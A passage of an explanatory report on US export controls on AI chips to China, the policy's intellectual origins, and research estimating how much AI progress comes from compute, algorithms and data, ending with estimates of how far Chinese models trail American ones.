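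The second threshold exempted chips for video game consoles, which are fast but used singly, and restricted those that developers connect by the thousand to train large models. The ban covered every buyer in China, including American companies with data centres there.

The second stage was chip design. Chinese designers cut off from American software might keep using old or pirated copies, so the rules targeted the factories that would make their chips. They relied on the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so a Taiwanese foundry that made a high-end AI chip for a Chinese designer would risk losing access to them.

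The third and fourth stages were chipmaking equipment and the components that go into it. For processors, the restrictions applied to roughly the 16-nanometre process and anything more advanced, and two kinds of memory had separate limits. At factories already making advanced chips, such as SMIC's 14-nanometre line, the ban also covered older and simpler equipment. CSIS concludes that Washington was trying to push Chinese chipmaking back below the level it had already reached. Washington hoped that blocking components would stop China from building replacement machines.

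The rules also barred American citizens and companies from helping China make advanced chips, even when the equipment came from abroad. This mattered because chipmakers constantly need their equipment suppliers' engineers to repair the machines and advise on their use. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, writes that American firms had to pull staff out of Chinese factories, and so lost much of their view of what went on inside.

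The four parts make sense as an answer to the objection that banning Nvidia's chips gives Chinese designers more customers. Those designers still need someone to manufacture their chips, and if foreign foundries won't and Chinese ones lack the machines, the extra demand helps much less. Buchanan may have come to support chip controls because the rules paired them with the equipment controls he had preferred all along, or because he had grown more confident that a few years' lead in AI was worth the long-run drawbacks. Both could be true, and his remarks to ChinaTalk fit either explanation.

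### The rules from 2023 to late 2026

Nvidia soon kept its sales going by making versions of its main chips for China, the A800 and H800, that were still fast but exchanged data at only 400 and 300 gigabytes per second. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange test and banned those chips too. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the threshold, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

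The replacement test used two numbers, total processing performance and performance density. The first is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The second is that score divided by the chip's area. The old threshold of 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers gives a score of 300 × 16 = 4,800. The new rules covered chips scoring as low as 1,600 if they had a high performance density. Without a density test, a company could have sold several small, efficient chips in place of one large one. The new rules also required licences for 43 more countries, because Chinese firms could buy chips through subsidiaries abroad.

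In 2024 Washington extended its chip controls to high-bandwidth memory, more foreign-made equipment and 140 more companies. One gap it was closing was at SMIC, where a bridge joined a restricted factory to an unrestricted one and an overhead track carried wafers between them.

The most ambitious step came in the administration's last week. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) explains the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy chips freely, adversaries such as China could buy almost none, and most other countries would each get about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, or twice that if they reached an agreement with Washington. The framework also restricted exports of the parameters of the most powerful private models, though no existing model met the threshold.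 Oracle, which sells cloud computing, called it "by far history's worst government technology idea".

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. In April 2025 it had stopped sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, but it allowed them again about three months later, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December Trump announced that he would also license the much more powerful H200. "This decision is nuts," Sullivan told the New York Times, as quoted in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right*. In January 2026 a Commerce Department rule introduced case-by-case review of licenses for chips of this class, which had previously been expected to be refused.

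Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then China was also holding up imports. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent take limited deliveries, but most of the chips that Washington had licensed for them, perhaps 100,000 each, had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

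In November 2026 a House committee released records showing that BIS had approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", so they don't show that the chips were delivered. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had also pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

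The same month, BIS also restricted the renting of chips to China from data centres abroad. Under a rule in force since November 19, exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with computing power above a total score of 12 million (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). An A100 scores 312 × 16, or just under 5,000, so the limit is about 2,400 A100s, enough to train GPT-3 in 12 days. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, because of the risk that buyers will pass them on.

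By December 2026 Washington was licensing the sale of powerful chips to China while restricting the rental of similar chips in Malaysia. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a choice between making deals with China and enforcing the controls robustly, and argues that something in between is more likely than either.

### Would Washington have done it anyway?

Several other explanations for the 2022 rules have nothing to do with the triad. One way to compare these explanations with the triad is to ask what policy each would have produced on its own. If officials acted because compute drives AI, they would have restricted chips according to how useful the chips are for AI, whoever the buyer was. The first of the four stages fits that description fairly well.

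The first Trump administration had already used export controls against Huawei, and in December 2020 it put SMIC on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of companies that need a licence to buy American goods. The Huawei controls used the same rule on foreign factories that Biden's officials later applied to AI chips, and they drove Huawei's chip-design arm out of the market for several years. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares the current controls with an older precedent, CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its partners kept advanced military technology from the Soviet bloc. In an interview with GZERO Media (2024), the former Commerce official Nazak Nikakhtar pointed out that a 2018 law had already made explicit the need to control emerging technologies.

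This history explains where the tools came from and why officials didn't need a new legal theory in 2022, but it doesn't explain the design of the controls. If officials had only continued the Huawei policy, they would have kept adding companies to the Entity List. They did add companies, but they also banned a class of chip for all of China.

A military motive explains the choice better. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. The university bought them through shell companies and kept building some of the world's leading supercomputers with them. This evasion gave even an official who cared only about weapons a good reason to stop trying to separate military buyers from civilian ones. BIS justifies the restrictions along similar lines, citing chips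 "critical for military advantage" and China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to make commercial technology available to the armed forces.

Buchanan confirms that the administration cited nuclear weapons and codebreaking to justify the rules. He says that these justifications were true and that the policy was sound even for people who didn't expect very powerful AI. But the technical threshold suggests that the chip rules were aimed mainly at AI. Simulations of nuclear weapons mostly need 64-bit numbers, while 16 bits or fewer are enough for neural networks. The A100 exceeded the threshold because of its speed on short numbers. On 64-bit numbers it is about 16 times slower and would have scored only about a quarter of the limit. The military case probably helped persuade agencies that had no view about AI, and it explains why the ban covered all of China, but not why officials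 set the threshold where they did.

Worry about supply chains is a weaker explanation for the chip restrictions, because a country afraid of running out of chips has little reason to stop selling them. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that shortages during the pandemic turned the administration's attention from individual Chinese firms to China's place in global supply chains. This explains the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 well, which provided about $52 billion to expand chip manufacturing in the United States. Buchanan himself calls the act a supply-chain policy that can be justified without believing in powerful AI.

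The government's existing habits help explain why it restricted chips. BIS has long licensed goods by their technical specifications, but it had no comparable system for training data or for ideas. Biden's officials did try to control something less tangible, the parameters of trained models, but the November 2026 rule removed that control along with most of the diffusion framework. The rule kept the worldwide reach of the controls on chips and added the new limits on renting them. The two administrations agreed on little else, but both found chips easier to regulate than models, as the 2024 study of compute governance would have predicted.

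Jason Matheny, who had run CSET and later worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, asked whether the government could find ten more chokepoints like the one in chips. Officials later did something similar for biology equipment, but Buchanan knows of nothing else on the scale of chips. Chips are unusual in this way because the chip industry is concentrated, not because of a theory of what drives AI.

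### Who persuaded whom

Officials in Washington disagreed about whether denying China chips would work. Chivvis reports that the Treasury Department expected China to adjust and make its own, which is close to the warning in Buchanan's 2020 report. But research from CSET and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, found that China would struggle to replace foreign chips because it lacked the expertise to build chipmaking equipment, and that this equipment relied on American technology. The commission's 2021 report had recommended tighter controls on the equipment.

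CSET therefore influenced the policy in at least two ways, only one of which involved the triad. Buchanan used the triad to argue that compute matters, but an official could accept that and still side with the Treasury. Khan and others argued from supply-chain research that the United States could withhold compute.

Paul Triolo, a persistent critic of the controls, gives a different account of their origins. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, he traces them to two ideas. The first is compute governance, the proposal to steer AI by restricting hardware, which came from people worried about the safety of advanced AI. He cites a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jack Clark and others, as an early example. The second is the use of chokepoints, which had become fashionable in Washington. He says a general concern about misuse narrowed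 to a concern about China around 2021 and 2022. If he is right, the triad was one of several routes by which the idea of restricting hardware reached the White House.

Triolo puts the cost of disruption to chip and equipment companies in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He also blames the controls for provoking China's restrictions on rare earths, which American missile guidance systems need, and for making cooperation on AI safety harder. He writes that the government did no cost-benefit analysis before October 2022, so nobody can say how much security the country gained in return. He also argues that Sullivan's promise of "a small yard and a high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies, gave way to controls on whole industries. A former senior official similarly complained to Chivvis that the phrase meant "too many things to too many people", even within the administration.

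The lack of a cost-benefit analysis is a serious omission, and Buchanan's description of the controls as "robustly good" is no substitute for one. Some of Triolo's other points are less convincing. He objects that nobody in the industry considered 16-nanometre chips advanced in 2022, when the leading manufacturers were making 7- and 5-nanometre chips. But Washington deliberately set the limit behind the frontier because it wanted to stop China well short of it. He also stresses that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies, which may be true, but Intel's processors reached the military university through companies that looked civilian too. Triolo has his own professional stake in the subject, as a partner working on China and technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group.

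Both Triolo and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draw attention to money and personal connections. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks and funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, paid for much of this work. It funded CSET, the think tank RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan knew one another through this network before they worked on the controls. Transformer discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its main funder.

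In their defence, the officials say they won the argument on its merits. Buchanan says that the heaviest lobbying came from companies that wanted to sell, "Nvidia chief amongst them", and that the policy survived it. According to Chivvis, Chhabra told an interviewer that the United States was at last "pushing back in the tech war" that China had waged for decades. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he argues more practically that America and its allies have a large advantage in chipmaking and should control the technology while China cannot make its own.

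The funding helps explain why a few researchers who had already worked out the same idea were in the relevant offices when Washington chose to restrict chips. It is poor evidence about whether the idea was correct. It is also weak evidence that the triad in particular shaped the choice, because the foundation supported many people who thought about compute in other terms.

### A reason, a vocabulary or a ranking?

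The triad probably didn't supply the reason for the controls. It is a list of three inputs with no argument for preferring one of them, and Buchanan's report treated the question of which matters most as academic. When ChinaTalk asked what had convinced him, he named the scaling laws paper and GPT-3, which he said were "enough for me and others heading to the Biden administration". Both appeared in the first half of 2020, shortly before his report.

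The triad is a more plausible explanation for the ranking, but not on its own. The ranking comes from the Foreign Affairs essay and its complaint that officials had neglected compute. Officials could see that one of the triad's three items was missing from their briefings without understanding neural networks. Buchanan says that few policymakers have technical understanding and that it carries great weight where it exists, and the triad was a way to pass on a little of it.

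Of the triad's influences on chip policy, its vocabulary has lasted longest. Liza Tobin, who worked on China at the National Security Council under both Trump and Biden, says in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that Washington has given China the means to overcome its "biggest constraint in the AI race", by which she means advanced chips. Feith (2026), in testimony to a Senate committee, used the phrase "principal chokepoint in the AI race". Neither now has to explain why a discussion of AI should focus on chips.

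But people who share the vocabulary can want opposite policies. David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, also thought that chips were central to the competition, but he concluded that the United States should sell them to China. He preferred Chinese AI running on American hardware to China learning to make its own chips. The Brookings article defends looser controls on the grounds that superintelligence is not close and AI progress has levelled off. That premise has become harder to defend, and Rhodium Group now treats AI systems that improve themselves as central to the debate. All these positions accept that compute matters. They differ on how soon AI will become decisive and how quickly China can replace what it cannot buy, and the triad does not address either question.

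If Buchanan had never written about the triad, the same group would probably have reached the White House with the same evidence and proposed much the same rules. The group itself would have been harder to replace than the framework. Without it, Washington might well have kept adding Chinese companies to a list until ChatGPT appeared, and only then started the long argument between agencies that the group had already finished.

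## How much of AI progress comes from each input?

US chip controls restrict compute, one of the three inputs. How much they set back a rival depends on how far better algorithms and data can make up for missing chips, so it helps to know how much each input has contributed to progress so far.

For some software, researchers have compared the contributions of algorithms and hardware by experiment. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. The testers ran 2019 solvers on 1999 computers and old solvers on 2019 computers. Both pairings solved about the same number of problems, so two decades of better software had helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

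Nobody has directly measured each input's share of progress in frontier AI. Training a 2012 design with today's compute, for example, would cost as much as training a frontier model and produce something nobody wants to use. Researchers instead infer the shares from published models and small experiments, and both approaches leave a lot of room for error.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

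Algorithmic efficiency is a measure of how little compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance with the methods of a given date. If last year's methods needed 100 units of compute to reach some test score and this year's need 50, efficiency has doubled. Multiplying it by the compute a developer actually has gives effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

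If a developer gets ten times as much compute and uses methods that are four times as efficient, its effective compute grows 40-fold. With the old methods, it would have needed 40 times the original compute to get the same result.

In an early measurement from image recognition, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) counted the operations needed to train newer networks to match AlexNet, from 2012. By 2019, a network called EfficientNet needed 44 times less compute, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. EfficientNet made 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as much arithmetic. The 44-fold figure depends somewhat on how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold.

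Hernandez and Brown also combined their result with OpenAI's finding that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold by 2018. Efficiency had risen 25-fold by then, so effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold (300,000 × 25).

Since the two factors multiply, a sensible way to divide the credit is to count doublings. A 300,000-fold increase in compute is about 18 doublings and a 25-fold increase in algorithmic efficiency is between four and five, so compute gets about four fifths of the credit. But Hernandez and Brown thought 25 was probably too low. Machine translation had become 61 times more efficient in three years. Their method also measures gains only after a system first reaches some level of performance, so it leaves out the invention that made that level possible. They were unsure whether hardware or algorithms had contributed more.

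### Estimates for language models

Ho and colleagues studied about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law and assumed that each parameter and each token of data became more useful every year:

loss = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the models' results. Effective parameters and effective data are the actual amounts multiplied by factors that grow steadily over time. Multiplying the two growth factors gives the growth in effective compute from better methods. The paper tested about 90 versions of the equation and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

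Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. Over two years, that is four doublings of compute and three of efficiency, so compute accounts for 57% of the total. More recent growth rates give nearly the same split. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, and if efficiency triples each year, compute accounts for 59%.

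These percentages are less certain than they look. Researchers can estimate compute, but they usually measure algorithmic progress as whatever improvement is left after accounting for compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth left after accounting for labour and capital. Any omissions or errors in the equation therefore end up in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

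Ho and colleagues assumed, for example, that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date. If the laboratories with the best methods also tend to use the most compute, it is hard to separate the effects of methods and compute using the equation. Parker Whitfill raised this objection, and Anson Ho concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that it is potentially devastating and could mean efficiency grew as much as nine times more slowly than estimated.

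Newer estimates mostly point to faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models from different years on one capability scale. It measures how capability rises with compute among models built the same way, then attributes the remaining improvement to better algorithms. Its main method gives a sixfold gain in efficiency a year, and two alternatives give tenfold and twentyfold gains. Ho's own best guess is tenfold a year once training after the initial text-prediction stage is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

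Ho acknowledges that the evidence is poor. One common method tracks the least training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. By this method, that is a fivefold gain in a month, which would compound to 240-million-fold in a year. Comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that used the same amount of training compute but does far better on a broad test of knowledge, implies a more believable gain of two- to fivefold a year.

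### Methods that pay off only at large scale

A yearly rate of algorithmic progress suggests a steady stream of inventions that each help everybody by the same factor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for those inventions and found too few to account for that rate.

The researchers started with ablation experiments, removing improvements from a small model one at a time and measuring how much extra compute it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two. Multiplied together, the individual savings came to 21.7-fold, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older design used for comparison, because the savings overlapped. Even with generous allowances for what they had not tested, the total stayed under 100-fold, whereas the estimate from Ho and colleagues implies about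 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

To find the rest, they trained transformers and LSTMs, the leading language-model design before the transformer, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at an easy level of performance to 29-fold at a harder one, and it reaches 352-fold when extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023. The Chinchilla correction, which balanced the number of parameters against the amount of data, contributes another 3.7-fold gain, which also grows with scale. All the other improvements together contribute 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, and the two that depend on scale account for 88% of the total when counted in doublings.

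The estimate of 352 relies on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the 2023 budget is 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, more than 100,000 times as much. A small error in the slope of either curve would change the estimate considerably. The general finding is more reliable than the exact figure because the transformer's growing advantage already appears within the experiments.

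If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM depends on scale, there is no correct way to divide the credit between the transformer and compute. A developer gets little of the gain from a transformer with little compute, or from an LSTM with a huge amount of it. The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use "mixture of experts", a design that runs only part of the network for each token. The efficiency advantage of these models over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about twofold.

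Large developers have gained much more from the same published ideas than small ones. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have produced only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that a decade of Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips, would have produced.

### Private methods or more chips?

A leading laboratory might owe its position to compute or to methods it keeps secret. Chip controls do much more against a rival if the lead comes from compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined these two explanations using 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, to its training compute, release date and developer. They treated the effect of the date as progress shared by the whole field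 and the effect of the developer as "secret sauce".

At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance. The main comparison is between Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and GPT-4.5, the best of the last. After a correction for guessing, they scored 30% and 85%, a gain of 2.5 points on the scale used in the analysis. More compute contributed 2.9 points, shared progress 0.7 and the developer's own methods 0.3. Each model's compute efficiency relative to what is typical for its developer subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 is less efficient for an OpenAI model than Llama 2 70B is for a Meta model.

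That subtraction may be partly due to a bad estimate. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues rely on a website's estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is eight times the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI knows of. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, the contribution from compute falls from 2.9 to about 2.2, and the subtraction of 1.3 shrinks by more than half. Compute would still be by far the largest factor. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without any models from that website and got the same general result.

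Below the frontier, by contrast, the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, with shared and private methods contributing about equally. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others, and two models from the same company could differ in efficiency by a factor of 40. Private methods are therefore valuable, but they have mainly helped companies make small models good and have done less to improve the best models.

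The study leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This is a serious gap because frontier capability, as measured by Epoch AI's index, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models of the older type. When Mertens and colleagues added the ten reasoning models they had excluded, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

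### Better methods or better data?

Most of this research doesn't measure data quality separately. If a developer needs less compute because it trains on better text, the saving counts as algorithmic progress. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that most of the measured progress is of this kind. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text, much of which they now generate with other models and tailor to the tasks they care about. Ho finds the argument plausible because the algorithms have changed too little to explain the measured gains. At a tenfold gain per year, DeepSeek-V3 would be roughly a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are not that different.

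In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the effects of better text and better training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe and one public collection of text, then trained small models on combinations of the two. The 2019 text was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 text, UltraFineWeb, comes from a much wider crawl of the web, filtered by a program trained to recognise text that improves models. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

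Multiplied together, those savings come to 44-fold. But Patel and Han report that the two changes combined saved 1.57-fold a year, or only 15-fold over six years. They regard the gains as mostly independent, because adding an effect for the recipe to an effect for the text explains 88% of the variation in test scores. Judging by the compute figures, the gains seem to overlap much more than that. If so, the 12-fold saving from data is only what data adds when nothing else changes, not its share of the total.

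The experiment probably understates the value of recipes at the frontier. Patel and Han point out that much research on model design has gone into keeping very large training runs from failing, which doesn't help in a small run. They also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Most of their datasets are drawn from the same public archive, and there is a limit to how much better a selection from it can get.

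Even so, the gains in this experiment came mainly from choosing and cleaning text, which supports the doubts CSET's researchers raised in 2020 about counting a country's raw data.

### Compute as a source of data and methods

The inputs are also hard to separate because developers use compute to produce the other two. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality human text later this decade. One response is to use compute to generate synthetic data, which is model output used to train other models or later versions of the same model.

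Distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, can make spending on compute look like algorithmic progress. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, for 3% of its training compute. By that measure, efficiency rose more than 30-fold. But DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, and the two together used 103% of BERT's compute. Researchers usually count only the smaller model's compute, so they attribute the saving to better algorithms. Mertens and colleagues found a 50-fold saving below the frontier, and the last model in that comparison, Nvidia's Minitron 4B, was also distilled. Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model and training the smaller version on the larger one's outputs.

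Reinforcement learning also turns compute into data, since the model learns from its own attempts at practice tasks and each attempt takes compute. It depends on earlier training too, because a model that never succeeds at a task has nothing to learn from. Millidge notes that reinforcement learning began to work well for language models partly because ordinary training had made them good enough to succeed some of the time.

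How far compute can replace human data is an open question. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, and warn that if it adds little, the main source of gains in ordinary text training will run out. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines possible data shortages in depth and concludes that they probably would not stop AI progress from accelerating, but would probably slow it down. Governments can most safely infer that a shortage of text makes chips more important, because the main substitute for human text requires them.

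Developers also need compute to find better methods. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, says that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Gundlach and colleagues warn that the opposite can also happen, and a method that looks useless in a small test might be excellent in a large one. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Developers therefore need large experiments to learn which methods work at scale. A developer short of chips can still copy what others publish, but it will have trouble making such discoveries itself.

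### The falling price of a fixed score

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks a different measure, the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

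This is the cost of running a finished model, so it provides little direct evidence about training. It also reflects cheaper chips and competition between sellers. For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that hardware contributes about 1.3-fold a year to the fall in prices and algorithms about threefold. Some of the remaining fall comes from extra training. By one estimate in the same paper, a developer can cut the compute needed for each answer about tenfold by spending 10 to 100 times as much on training.

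Prices also fall fastest when a capability is new. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies briefly charge extra for a new capability until competitors match it.

### A hypothetical rival with a fifth of the compute

Suppose a leader and a rival use the same methods, but the rival has one fifth of the leader's compute. Neither gets more chips. Algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and each new method reaches both immediately. The table sets the leader's current effective compute at 100.

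| Months from now | Leader's effective compute | Rival's effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 6 | 173 | 35 |
| 12 | 300 | 60 |
| 18 | 520 | 104 |

The rival needs a fivefold gain in efficiency to reach 100. At threefold a year this takes log 5 ÷ log 3 = 1.46 years, or just under 18 months. It can then train a model as good as the leader's best today. But the leader has used the same methods to reach 520 after 18 months, so it is still five times ahead. If the leader also increased its compute fivefold a year while the rival's stayed fixed, the gap after 18 months would be more than 50 to one, but the rival would still reach 100 on the same date.

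The delay in years equals the logarithm of the compute gap divided by the logarithm of the yearly gain in efficiency. It is therefore very sensitive to a rate that nobody knows well. Across Ho's range, the 18-month delay could be as long as 28 months, at twofold a year, or as short as five, at 50-fold. Tighter controls also have diminishing returns. Cutting the rival's compute from a fifth of the leader's to a fiftieth adds about 25 months at threefold a year, and only 12 at tenfold.

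A real rival might take longer than this, because it would get less from methods that work best at large scale and the leader might keep its best methods secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets catch up. It accepts that secrecy could slow them substantially but finds that they still catch up in the long run unless shared progress stops completely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the amount of compute. A rival whose compute never grew would then stop improving, perhaps for good, below the leader's present level. But few rivals would go years without any new chips, and a developer limited to small training runs would look for methods that suit them, as university researchers already do.

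A real rival might also be faster because it is copying something that exists. It knows the result is possible, and it may be able to train on the leader's outputs. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues that the compute needed to match a level somebody has already reached falls far faster than threefold a year. At the rate in its title, the rival would need less than five months. A commenter there thinks this rate is too high, and a rate drawn from test scores probably does overstate the progress of models built to do well on tests. But Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* also reports that capabilities spread quickly, with the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier.

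Denying a rival compute can therefore preserve a lead, but it does not keep any given capability out of the rival's reach for long. Whether that is enough depends on what the government fears. Sullivan said in 2022 that the aim was as large a lead as possible, and chip controls suit that aim well. They are useful wherever the outcome depends on who has the better system, such as when one side's AI searches for flaws in software that the other side's AI is defending.

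These controls are much less useful against a capability that is dangerous at a fixed level, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. A model that reaches that level is dangerous even if the leader's models have become better still. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the same problem for safety rules that apply above a set amount of training compute. As efficiency improves, regulators have to keep lowering the threshold, and eventually dangerous training may fit on small clusters that nobody monitors, or even on one consumer graphics card. Against such dangers, controls provide months or years to prepare vaccines or repair software, and their value depends on what governments do with that time.

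## Did restricting chips hold back Chinese AI, and does compute measure the threat?

Washington's chip controls depend on two claims about compute. One is that a shortage of chips will lead Chinese developers to build weaker frontier models, or build them later. The other is that the models that take the most compute to train are the ones to worry about. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, the controls might have delayed Chinese chatbots by a year without affecting Chinese missiles.

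### How far behind are Chinese models?

By one count, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was about three months behind proprietary models in early December 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted back from the day each developer published its model's parameters to the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as high. The scores come from the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to compare models from different years on a common scale. Kimi scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's parameters on November 4. By December 3 the gap was 93 days, because it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model.

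Moonshot had released the model itself on October 23, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Measured from that date, the gap was only 52 days.

Comparing open with proprietary models only approximates a comparison of China with the United States. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on December 3, so some of the gap must come from what companies choose to give away. Raschka's method also leaves out Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, whose parameters are private. Alibaba claims the model rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, November 2026).

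Longer records show a wider gap. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. For open-weight models from any country, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets a lag of 4.4 months from different evidence, the length of task that a model can finish. The independent evaluator METR rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means that the leaders can manage tasks 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74 times as long. If the leader can handle a 12-hour task, the follower can handle one of about seven hours, so someone whose tasks take an hour would hardly notice the difference.

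News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is not very informative because it depends on the scale used. Bloomberg Intelligence, quoted in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. On Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro is 8% below the leader, Claude Fable 5.2 (337 against 368), but on its Intelligence Index, Kimi is 28% below the same model (47 against 65).

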